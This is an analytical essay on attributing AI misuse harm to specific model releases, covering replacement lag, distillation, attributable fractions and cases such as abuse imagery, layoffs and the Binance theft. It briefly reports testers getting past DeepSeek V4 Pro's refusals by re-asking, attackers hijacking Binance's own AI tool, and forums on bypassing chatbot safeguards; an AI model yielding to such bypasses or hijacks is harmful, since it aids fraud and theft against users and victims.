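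Researchers disagree on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since, while AISI found that it shrank for cyber capabilities. Both findings could be right because they cover different capabilities. For a new release, it seems safer to start from the lag in the relevant field, widen the range considerably, and allow some chance of a lead as long as GPT-4's.

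### What the measurements leave out

In the example, 4 months is the time until developer B offers the capability to the people who misuse it. A benchmark lag can be shorter or longer than that.

The first substitute for a model is often a closed rival rather than an open model. The Decoder reports that a new model has taken the top spot on Epoch AI's index 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. If misusers could switch to the next closed model, a seven-week lag would reduce developer A's impact from 400 incidents to about 160. Seven weeks is only a rough guide to the lag, though, because the next leader could come from the same developer, and a rival might match the leader without overtaking it.

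Leading companies don't always release their best models, so a closed developer may be further ahead than the public record shows. A rival may also have an equivalent model finished and waiting. It could then launch four months after the first release even though it needed only a week to prepare. To forecast what that rival would do, an analyst needs to know about its plans as well as its past launches.

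To measure what models can do, AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models they compared with K3. The public can't do this. In July 2026, Epoch AI noted that no open model had yet matched the cyber capabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic reserve for vetted users. Someone who can neither get vetted nor bypass the filters can't use a closed model as a substitute and has to wait for a comparable open one. That model's safeguards are unlikely to be much of an obstacle. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

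**Price.** A slightly worse but much cheaper substitute can cause more harm than the original. AISI estimated that a full run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far. Spending more on each attempt can also make up for a weaker model. Lyptus measured the length of the tasks a model could complete, in hours of human work. Raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens (units of text the model processes) increased that length from 3.1 hours to 10.5. The same study found that models' task length had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress, considerably more than the lag. An open model might not gain as much from a larger budget, but if it did, a patient attacker with a cheap model would have waited much less time for the capability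 than the benchmarks imply.

**Ease of use.** People who can't run a model as large as Kimi K3 have to wait for a smaller one with the same capability. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the leading models from up to a year earlier. People who can't rent computing power without attracting attention may have to wait about that long.

Since these factors affect people differently, a careful estimate gives a separate lag for each group, such as intelligence services, criminal gangs and teenagers with laptops. The total impact is the sum of the groups' impacts, each calculated from that group's incidents and lag.

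### How a release speeds up its rivals

So far, we have assumed that B arrives in month 4 whatever A does. Rivals are rarely that independent, because one release can give the others training material, methods, confidence and a reason to hurry.

#### Training on a rival's outputs

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a stronger "teacher" model, collects the answers, discards the poor ones and trains its own "student" model on the rest. The number of answers can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. After translating them, the researchers had 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train an Alibaba model.

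Many Chinese and open-model companies have about a tenth of the computing power of the leading American ones. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the computing power they need several-fold, which narrows the gap but does not close it. Small students perform much worse than their teachers. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a hard mathematics test, while students trained on its outputs scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. A developer that wants a model to reason well in many settings also has to let it learn by trial and error, which takes equipment and computing power that distillation can't supply.

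In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). According to the agencies, the companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, partly through middlemen known as "transfer stations" that hide where requests come from. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say it makes development times "significantly shorter."

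The advisory is good evidence that rivals use each other's releases, but "significantly shorter" can't be turned into a number of months. Some of its dates also conflict. The agencies say DeepSeek collected material for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had also released R1 in January 2025, before that period ended. Later versions of V3 might explain part of the mismatch.

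People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. Each side has a motive for its account, since the US is trying to justify tighter controls and Chinese companies want credit for their work.

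The difference between the two accounts matters less for attribution than it seems to. The investment firm Sequoia Capital argues in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that Chinese labs have excellent researchers and strong models of their own, and that distillation helps them close the expensive final gap between a strong model and a nearly leading one. If so, distillation could contribute a small share of a model's capabilities and still account for most of the months by which the model arrived early.

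The advisory also claims that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 launched in June 2026, and K3 appeared less than seven weeks later, on July 16. Most of the work on K3 must have been under way before Fable 5 launched, so using its data can hardly have saved Moonshot more than part of the final stage. But the agencies list more than a dozen older American models that Moonshot also used, so Moonshot may depend heavily on American releases in general but only slightly on any one of them.

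When the first release has open weights, a rival can start from the model itself instead of imitating it from the outside. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. A modified version could appear within days of an open release, but it would not have existed without that release.

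#### Methods, proof and pressure

Published methods save rivals the work of finding them, and even a developer that publishes very little shows that the capability is possible. Ho compares this to the first four-minute mile, which showed other runners that it could be done. A small academic team with little information to go on came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering, several other labs followed within months, some using several times less computing power for training.

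When similar models appear soon after a release, that is weaker evidence than it seems that they depended on it, because several labs may already have been working on the same idea. Ho points out that even a lab that understood a new method on the day of release would need to run its own training, which might take three months. If a complete, separately trained equivalent appears after six weeks, its developer had probably started before the release.

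Competitive pressure can change when and how rivals release models without improving their ability to build them. After DeepSeek published R1's weights, several other Chinese labs published theirs, including Baidu, which had been committed to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason for the change. R1 therefore seems to have influenced Baidu's decision to open its model, which matters a great deal for misuse, even if it did not affect Baidu's research. A rival may also cut safety testing short after a competitor's launch, and investors may pay for more chips in response. These effects are plausible, but nobody appears to have estimated how many months they shift a rival's release, and most of the evidence is companies' statements about their own motives.

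### Does holding back slow rivals or give them the lead?

If a release speeds up rivals, withholding it should slow them down. K3's uneven results are some of the best evidence for this. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 is weak at hacking because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, which would have left Moonshot few such answers to collect. K3 could then have learned general coding from Claude without learning to write the hardest exploits. The measured lags also fit this explanation. Open models trail by about 4 months on Epoch AI's general index, where outputs are freely available, and by 6 to 7 months on its cyber index, where companies restrict them.

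This evidence is suggestive at best. Developers may train harder on the skills that general benchmarks reward, which would also shorten the general lag. Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking. AISI also found a lag of only four months on its short cyber tasks, even though safeguards apply to those too. A better test would compare how quickly rivals caught up on many capabilities, some blocked and some not, and account for how much each rival prioritized them.

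If the explanation is right, a developer can still sell a model and slow the spread of one dangerous skill by blocking the outputs that would teach it. Keeping an impressive model in-house denies rivals all of its outputs, but if the developer announces the model, they still learn that such a model is possible.

However, many people in the industry argue that restraint lets a less careful developer take the lead. This argument is strongest when the rival trains its own leading models from its own research, because it loses little if a competitor withholds a model and gains that competitor's customers. Copying mainly helps a developer catch up, as Ho notes, so K3's win over Fable 5 in front-end coding is hard to explain by distillation alone, and Moonshot was evidently capable of some advances by itself. Even a developer that only copies can often find another model to copy, as Moonshot's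 long list of sources shows, so one company's restraint may achieve little unless others do the same.

The word "lead" can also mean either a commercial lead or a technical one. A developer that withholds a model gives up sales, and possibly the chance to set standards for how others use the technology, but its own researchers can still use the model to build the next one. In April 2026 Ho thought the advantage from this internal use was modest but likely to grow. Withholding therefore threatens the developer's commercial lead first, and its technical lead only if it needs the lost revenue to pay for computing power and staff.

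Holding back a release probably slows followers that learn from the developer, but it probably does little to slow peers. It could even speed up a peer that sees a chance to be first. For a given release, it is therefore useful to find out whether the company that would have offered the capability next was a follower or a peer.

### Correcting the lag for dependent rivals

Suppose developer B is a follower. When A releases its model, B still needs 7.5 months of computing and 1.5 months of testing and other work. Training on the outputs of A's model cuts B's computing to a third, or 2.5 months, so B launches 4 months after A. Without A's model, B would have taken 9 months.

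The observed lag is 4 months, but the time-shift formula should use 9 months. A's impact is then 9 × 100 = 900 incidents, not 400, and its share of the 3,600 rises from 11% to 25%. The first 400 incidents happen while A is the only supplier. The other 500 happen between months 4 and 9, when B's model is also available, and some of the culprits may use only B's model. All 500 still count toward A's impact, because without A's release nobody would have offered the capability yet.

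The correction also changes what A could have achieved by waiting:

| What A does instead | Incidents prevented if B arrives in month 4 regardless | Incidents prevented if B would need 9 months without A's model |
|---|---|---|
| Releases 2 months later | 200 | 200 |
| Releases 6 months later | 400 | 600 |
| Never releases | 400 | 900 |

With a dependent rival, each extra month of waiting prevents more incidents, until month 9. Restricting access can both reduce misuse of A's model and delay B. Suppose A admits only vetted users, which stops 95% of the misuse of its model and leaves B with so little to copy that it arrives in month 8. This prevents 95 incidents a month for 8 months, or 760, compared with 380 if B would have arrived in month 4 anyway.

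Developer C played no part in the original calculation, but its launch date now limits A's impact. If B would have needed 15 months without A, but C was working independently and would still have launched in month 10, the capability would have arrived in month 10 and A's impact would be 1,000 incidents. If C also relied on A's model and would not have launched until month 14 without it, the impact would be 1,400. In general, the analyst has to estimate when each rival would have launched without A's release and use the earliest date.

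The correction is smaller if B could have trained on another company's model instead. Suppose another company releases a closed model one month after A's, with filters that stop criminals but ordinary outputs that are just as useful to B for training. Without A, B would start copying a month later and launch in month 5, so A's release would have caused 500 additional incidents. The correction can also be negative. If B is a peer that would have rushed to launch in month 3 after seeing A hold back, A's release caused only 300 additional incidents.

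Usually nobody knows which of these explanations is true, but some evidence can help narrow the possibilities. The most useful is probably the date B began its main training run, because anything B finished before A's release can't have depended on it. B's training data would show how much of it came from A's model and how much from others. Investigators can also check whether B's model is as strong in areas where A's outputs were unavailable, and how long B took to match earlier models that their developers kept private. Most of these records belong to B, which has little reason to share them. A may have logs of suspicious accounts, which show roughly how much B copied but not how long B would have taken without copying.

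The analyst can then assign a probability to each possibility. If, without A's release, B had a 50% chance of arriving in month 4, a 30% chance of month 6 and a 20% chance of month 9, the average is 5.6 months. At the example's constant rate, A's expected impact is 560 incidents.

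## Measuring the harm and linking it to AI and to one model

The time-shift formula multiplies the replacement lag by a rate of harm. The example assumes a rate of 100 incidents a month, but real statistics rarely contain such a figure. Police forces usually count frauds and break-ins without recording whether the culprit used AI. An analyst therefore has to establish that the harm rose, that AI caused the rise, and which models the culprits used.

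Evidence for one link does not establish the others. Fraud losses can rise for reasons other than AI, such as more people banking online. A chat log can prove that a fraudster drafted an email with a particular model, but the same fraudster might otherwise have written it by hand. For fraud and cybercrime, the link between the harm and AI is especially weak. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, 2026) notes that reports of AI-enabled crime are increasing but that systematic evidence of how AI might facilitate it is lacking.

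### The attributable fraction

The attributable fraction is the share of all cases of a harm that would not have occurred without a given exposure. Epidemiologists use it to estimate, for example, how many lung cancers smoking causes. Let RR, the rate ratio, be the rate of harm with AI divided by the rate without it. Then:

attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

Suppose there would be 333 frauds a month without AI, and there are 433 with it. The extra 100 can stand for the incidents in the running example. AI has raised fraud by 30%, so RR is 1.3. The attributable fraction is 0.3 / 1.3, or 23%, which is smaller than 30% because it is a share of the higher total. The fraction is more than one half only when RR is above 2, which matters in courts that ask whether something was "more likely than not" the cause.

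This formula compares a whole population with and without AI. Researchers more often compare exposed people with unexposed people. If a share *p* of the population is exposed, the fraction for the whole population is p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1)). If AI-written messages raise the fraud rate by 30% among the people who receive them, and half the population receives them, the fraction is 0.15 / 1.15, or 13%.

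The third link is between AI-assisted fraud and one model. If culprits used developer A's model in 40% of AI-assisted frauds, a simple estimate of its share of all frauds is 40% of 23%, or about 9%, which is about 40 of the 433 each month.

The 9% estimate assumes that AI caused the same proportion of the frauds committed with A's model as of all AI-assisted frauds. Some people who use AI to commit fraud would have done so anyway, so AI does not cause every fraud it is used in. Suppose culprits used AI in 200 of the 433 frauds, including 80 in which they used A's model, and 100 of the 200 would not have happened without AI. The estimate then counts half of the 80, or 40, as caused by AI. But the true number could be as low as zero if A's customers are mostly experienced fraudsters, or as high as 80 if they are mostly beginners. A's share of the 433 frauds could therefore be anything from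 0% to 18%.

The rate ratio is also a net figure. If AI caused 120 extra frauds a month while banks used it to stop 20 others, RR would still be 1.3. Its accuracy depends on the estimate of what would have happened without AI. If RR could plausibly be between 1.1 and 1.5, the attributable fraction for AI as a whole could be anywhere from 9% to 33%, even before trying to attribute any of the harm to one model.

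A's share of the harm, even if measured perfectly, would differ from its counterfactual impact. Over 36 months, A's model would account for 1,440 AI-caused frauds, or 9% of the total. But withholding it would have prevented only 400, or under 3%, because its users could have switched to B's model. Usage can also understate the impact, since a release that speeds up a rival causes some of the frauds committed with the rival's model.

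### Records that can identify a model

Closed-model developers can read their own logs, and some publish accounts of the misuse they find. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude Code tool to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. Such reports are excellent evidence for the third link because the developer can see the requests. They are much weaker evidence for the second, since the developer doesn't know what the criminal would have done without the model, or what a banned customer does next with another developer's model.

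Misuse reports are also a poor basis for statistics. A developer finds only some of the misuse on its service and chooses which cases to publish. Ranking developers by the number of published cases will therefore put the most diligent closed developers at the top and open-weight developers, which can't see most of the misuse of their models, at the bottom, whatever the true distribution of harm.

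Incident databases cover more developers. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined three public databases and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They warn that the databases rely on media coverage and so miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI appears in more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. That could reflect how much harm its models do, how many people use them, or how much journalists write about the company.

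Counting database entries is a bad way to estimate RR. Allmendinger and colleagues treat an ongoing episode as one incident, so a scam with 10,000 victims can count the same as a single bad answer from a chatbot. They link each incident to the companies that provided or deployed the AI system, but not to the supplier of a general-purpose model inside it, which is often the developer whose release is in question. For 865 of the 1,901 incidents they matched to companies' securities filings, they had only the date under which the database listed the incident, not the date the harm began. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of these incidents in their filings.

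Sometimes an output contains a watermark or metadata that can help identify the model that produced it. *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, notes that an image's metadata can show which models and software produced it, but that people can often remove it entirely. A missing mark is therefore not evidence that an image is authentic or that it came from a model that doesn't mark its output.

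Investigators can also use a detector to guess the source from the image alone. Even a small error rate can make many of the matches wrong. Suppose a detector recognizes 90% of the images made by one model but also assigns to that model 5% of everything else. If the model made 5% of a collection, correct matches will make up 4.5% of the collection and false ones 4.75%, so more than half the matches will be wrong. Detectors also miss some AI-made images. When Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, searched the website 4chan for AI-made sexual images of real people, a leading commercial detector found 13,539. A second detector, trained to recognize photographs that someone had only partly altered, found another 2,363.

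Court cases can produce evidence that nobody would publish voluntarily. A judge can order a company to preserve its logs or hand them over. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. But lawsuits don't represent harms as a whole. People sue when they know whom to blame and the loss justifies the cost, which rules out most victims of diffuse harm. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, and a settlement can keep the underlying records private.

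### Comparing outcomes before and after a release

When no record identifies the model, researchers can check whether the harm changed around a release date. A simple before-and-after comparison is weak because other things change at the same time. A difference-in-differences design is stronger. It takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change in a comparison group that the release should not affect.

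Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, applied it to fake reviews. They collected 13.8 million reviews posted on Trustpilot in 2023 and 2024, and identified ten dates on which OpenAI released new models or cut its prices. They compared the seven days before each date with the seven days after. Their comparison group was verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed purchase or experience. Unverified reviews are easier to fake, so better or cheaper AI should affect them more.

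After the OpenAI dates, the share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points more among unverified reviews than verified ones, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points more. New models, not price cuts, drove the effect. Lerman and colleagues suggest that companies were using AI to attack competitors. One-star reviews made up about 26% of the average company's daily reviews before these dates, so the estimate implies an attributable fraction of only about 1%. This fraction is for an improvement in AI over one week, not for AI as a whole.

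The result is suggestive, but nobody identified any individual review as AI-written. Trustpilot removes about 6% of reviews as fake, and the releases might have changed what its filters caught. The estimate is also less certain than the millions of reviews suggest, because there were only ten events. Unrelated bursts of complaints in two or three of the event weeks could account for much of the effect if they appeared mainly in unverified reviews.

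Two studies of the bond market show how much the results depend on which model releases researchers include. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that long-term US bond yields fell around major model releases, almost all of them closed. Together, the 2023 and 2024 releases appeared to lower yields by 1.5 percentage points, a very large effect. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the analysis with 47 releases, 23 of them open-weight, using a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release.

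The yield on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around open ones. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the effect was close to zero. The rise around open releases was less certain, since some tests could not distinguish it from the general trend.

These studies measure investors' beliefs about AI, but a study of harm would face the same problems. The 47 windows total about 1,450 trading days, roughly twice the number in the whole period, so a typical day falls within the windows of two releases. Björkegren's method can separate their effects only by assuming that they add together. It also assumes that companies don't time their releases to coincide with other events that move bond yields. Yields began to move about seven trading days before a release, so news might have leaked or something else might have been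 responsible.

Choosing the date can be difficult even for a single release. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a study of share prices around 29 frontier releases, lists DeepSeek's R1 twice: on January 20, 2025, when the model came out, and on January 27, when the US stock market reacted.

Criminals may take much longer than investors to respond. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) tracks discussions on cybercrime forums after the release of ChatGPT. Threads about some topics increased around the time of new model releases, but threads about reselling OpenAI credits and getting past chatbots' safeguards didn't increase until a few months later. A seven-day window would miss a delay like that, while a six-month window would capture it but also include several other releases.

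Release-date studies are therefore best at detecting quick reactions to large, unexpected releases. Finding no effect within a week is weak evidence that a release did no harm. When a study finds an effect, it shows what the release added to the models already available, but not how soon a rival would have added the same thing.

### Sexual abuse imagery and open image models

The third link is unusually well documented for sexual images made without consent, including images of children. In *Generative ML and CSAM* (June 2023), Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff warned that people were using open image models to make child sexual abuse material. Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, identified Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular base model among offenders two years after its October 2022 release, in the case study *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*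 (2024).

Other researchers have found a similar concentration in sexual imagery of adults. Over 41 days in early 2026, Cui and colleagues found 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people on one 4chan board. They attribute 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and just over 42% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family. The image figure relies on uncertain estimates from a commercial detector. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) also finds that a few open-weight models, including Wan, account for a disproportionate share of sexual AI video.

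This is well documented partly because users publicly share modified versions of the models, which usually identify the original. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants designed to depict identifiable people, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. A variant built on Stable Diffusion is good evidence that someone used Stable Diffusion, but its download count does not show how many images people made with the variant.

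The first link is hard to measure. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, analysts recorded 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, more than 260 times as many. Reports containing realistic AI imagery rose from 193 to 491. But the total number of AI images and videos rose only from about 7,000 to about 8,000. The charity cautions that its video count depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. It also says new open-weight video models may have contributed to the rise in videos, and some offenders may have switched from still images to video.

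Showing that an image was AI-generated does not establish the second link, because its maker might have produced something similar with older software, as Kapoor and colleagues showed with Photoshop and the Telegram bot. It is more useful to ask whether AI led to the abuse of people whom nobody would otherwise have targeted. Cui and colleagues report that 56% of the items they found depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with under 5% in earlier studies. This is not strong evidence of new victims, because some of the difference must come from a major site in the earlier research that allowed only celebrity targets.

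Even when we know which model was used, we may not know how much harm would have occurred without it. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that some offender forums warn members against using cloud-based models because the provider could identify them. For these offenders, a closed image model would not have been a substitute for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the replacement lag lasts until the release of the next suitable open model. Offenders continued to prefer Stable Diffusion 1.5 after newer open models became available, which could mean either that they would have found it hard to switch or that they had no reason to try.

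Hawkins and colleagues found that people created deepfake variants faster after August 2024, when the open image model Flux came out. Flux may have contributed to this speedup, but so may techniques for customizing image models, which were also improving at about that time.

Thorn lists several organizations behind Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it is not even obvious whose decision to examine. Runway released the model, building on work with a research group at a Munich university. Stability AI supplied computing power, and the nonprofit LAION assembled the data, which turned out to include child abuse images. Thorn finds it hard to predict what would have happened if these organizations had taken more care. It judges that cleaning the data would have had limited effect unless the hobbyists who later modified the model had been equally careful.

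### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

The cause of layoffs is harder to establish than their number. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, so 208,000 is about 0.3% of all layoffs and dismissals over those 42 months.

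The count relies on the reasons companies give for layoffs. A company that hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient. Another may cut staff to pay for computing power, in which case AI caused the layoffs but did not take over the work. The count could also be too low, since some companies will avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. It also misses jobs lost when a company responds to AI by not replacing people who leave, because no one is laid off.

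To find out whether AI caused the losses, researchers would need to compare jobs that AI can do with similar jobs that it can't. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend. These jobs may offset the layoffs in a national total, but they don't help a graphic designer who was laid off, so an analyst has to specify whether the harm is fewer jobs overall or losses to particular people.

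Companies occasionally name the model's developer. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. That did not mean Klarna had laid off 700 people. In 2025 it began recruiting human agents again after its chief executive acknowledged that cost cutting had lowered quality. Even where a named model did replace workers, another might have done the same, because several other developers were selling models that could handle customer service. The effect of any one release on employment is probably short-lived and too small to measure, even if the effect of AI as a whole is large.

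### The Binance theft

The harm from a single large crime can be easier to measure than to link to AI. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). The harm and its size are known, but the part AI played is disputed.

In November, Futurism reported on Binance's investigation, which described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

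Segal's point affects which release an analyst should examine. In most misuse cases, the attacker chooses a model because it is capable. Here the victim had chosen the AI tool and given it access, which the attackers exploited. If the tool ran on another company's model, withholding that model would have helped only if Binance had then used a safer tool or none.

The hackers might also have succeeded without Binance's tool. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, and that theft is not known to have involved an AI tool. But the hackers evidently found Binance's tool worth hijacking, so it probably made the job easier, faster or more profitable.

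An attributable fraction can express this in principle. If the hackers had a 30% chance of success without the tool and a 40% chance with it, RR would be 1.33 and the fraction 25%, or about $1.6 billion of the loss. But nobody can estimate those probabilities from one theft. An analyst would need data on many attempted thefts from exchanges, including failed ones, some made with such tools and some without. A detailed reconstruction of this theft could still show whether the tool gave the hackers something they had no other way to get, which would be more informative than a percentage based on guesses.

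### What climate attribution has that AI lacks

Climate scientists face a similar problem because many companies' emissions contribute to each heatwave. But *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) estimates the damage from individual companies' emissions, and finds that those linked to Chevron very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in heat-related economic losses from 1991 to 2020.

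They first ran a simple climate model with all historical emissions, and again without one company's, to find how much that company had raised global temperature. They then estimated how much hotter this had made the hottest days in each region. Finally, they used past data on heat and economic growth to convert the extra heat into lost income.

AI researchers lack what each of these steps requires. The first requires a record of how much each company contributed. Historians of the fossil fuel industry can reconstruct emissions from production figures, but no similar record exists for AI, least of all for open-weight models running on private computers. The contributions also have to be comparable. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, but the harm from a given amount of AI use depends on whether people are using it for, say, homework or phishing emails.

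The second step relies on well-tested physics that connects emissions to temperature, but no theory of similar quality links the release of a model to the number of frauds. The third step uses decades of data from many regions, over which the relationship between heat and growth stayed stable enough to measure. AI models and the defenses against them can change substantially within a year, so a relationship estimated from last year's frauds may no longer hold. Even with these advantages, the upper estimate for Chevron is more than four times the lower one.

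Some of these gaps could narrow if developers and hosting companies reported usage by category, and if police recorded whether a crime involved AI and which model. Governments or developers could also introduce a capability in different places at different times, which would let researchers compare places that have it with places that don't yet.

But better data would not remove one limitation of the climate method. Callahan and Mankin subtracted Chevron's emissions and left every other company's unchanged, without asking how much more oil competitors would have sold if Chevron had never existed. Applying the same method to AI would mean removing developer A's model and assuming that none of its users switched to B's. This could be reasonable for measuring A's contribution when dividing responsibility among developers. But using it to estimate A's counterfactual impact would repeat the mistake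 of counting 1,440 incidents when withholding the model would have prevented 400.

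## Dividing responsibility among several releases

Developer A could have prevented 400 incidents by never releasing its model, if B and C would have launched in months 4 and 10 regardless. Neither B nor C could have prevented any by holding back alone, because B's misusers would have used A's model and C's could have used A's or B's. The three developers' counterfactual impacts add up to 400 incidents, although none of the 3,600 would have happened if all three had held back.

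The other 3,200 incidents are overdetermined, meaning that two or more causes were each enough to produce the harm. A but-for cause is one without which the harm would not have happened, and no single release is a but-for cause of any incident from month 4 on. Even two developers holding back their releases together would prevent relatively few incidents: 1,000 for A and B, 400 for A and C, and none for B and C.

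Philosophers and lawyers worked on this problem long before AI, using examples such as polluted streams, merging fires and firing squads. Some try to find a difference that each party made, while others argue that a party can share responsibility without having made one.

### Arguments that one act makes no difference

*It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, an essay by the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), separates the excuse that someone else will do it if I don't from the excuse that my contribution is too small to matter. Glover thinks such arguments are hard to answer for people who judge acts mainly by their consequences.

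Glover's best-known example concerns small contributions. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl, each has stolen a lunch. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, but all the lunches are still gone. Glover counts each contribution as a fraction of the harm instead of as zero, so each bandit has still stolen the equivalent of one lunch.

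Glover's principle helps with some diffuse harms. Suppose the 3,600 incidents make people stop trusting email from their banks, but no single incident lowers trust enough for a survey to detect. Under the principle, each incident counts as a small part of that loss. But the principle does not help with developer B, whose contribution is not small. B's model could by itself have supported all 3,200 incidents after month 4, and it made no difference only because A's model was already available.

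*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) argues that many acts that seem to make no difference have a small chance of making a large one. If a butcher orders another 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold, only one purchase in 25 triggers an order. A shopper who doesn't know the current count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to be raised and killed, so the expected effect of a purchase is one chicken. More generally, if *n* acts together cause a harm *H*, and each is equally likely to have triggered it, the expected harm of each act is *H*/*n*.

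If the three developers were like these shoppers, each would have an expected impact of 1,200 incidents. But developers usually know more than the shoppers do. Once A has published its weights, B knows that its own release won't trigger anything. Before then, B might think there is a 20% chance that A will never release, which would make B's expected impact 20% of the 600 incidents between its own launch and C's, or 120. So under Kagan's method, B has some reason to hold back while A's plans are uncertain, but none after A releases.

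Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, raises a similar objection to Kagan's argument. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) explains that a shopper who knows how much slack the supply chain has may be confident that one purchase is far from the threshold. The average effect of a purchase is then a poor guide to the effect of this one.

Kagan's calculation also requires that some act trigger the harm. He considers a torture machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person and each adding too little current for the victim to feel. If no switch changes how the victim feels, flipping one has no chance of making a difference that matters, so its expected effects can't make it wrong. Kagan argues that such cases are impossible, because a series of steps that each leave the pain the same can't end in agony.

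The philosopher Julia Nefsky calls the general difficulty "the Problem of Collective Harm." In a 2011 reply to Kagan, she objected that there may be no precise point at which the pain gets worse, just as no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. In that case no single switch makes the pain worse, although the thousand switches together cause agony. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) that descriptions of such cases must be mistaken, since either many acts each do a tiny amount of harm or a few acts do a lot.

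Nefsky's objection could apply to a gradual loss of trust, but it matters less for the 3,600 incidents, because the police can count them. The problem in B's case is that B knows where the threshold was and that A had already crossed it.

### Acts that harm together

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines two people who shoot someone at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed the victim, so given the other's shot, neither person's act made the victim worse off. Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. An act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the outcome would have been the same without it.

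Parfit limits the set to the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without this limit, the set could include Fred Astaire, who had no part in the killing, because the victim would have lived if Astaire and the two killers had all acted differently.

In the example, that group is A alone for the first 4 months, A and B for the next 6, and all three developers for the last 26. A therefore belongs to the group behind all 3,600 incidents, B to the group behind 3,200 and C to the group behind 2,600. A fourth developer whose model was harmless would belong to none of these groups. The figures count many incidents two or three times and add up to 9,400, so they are not shares of the total.

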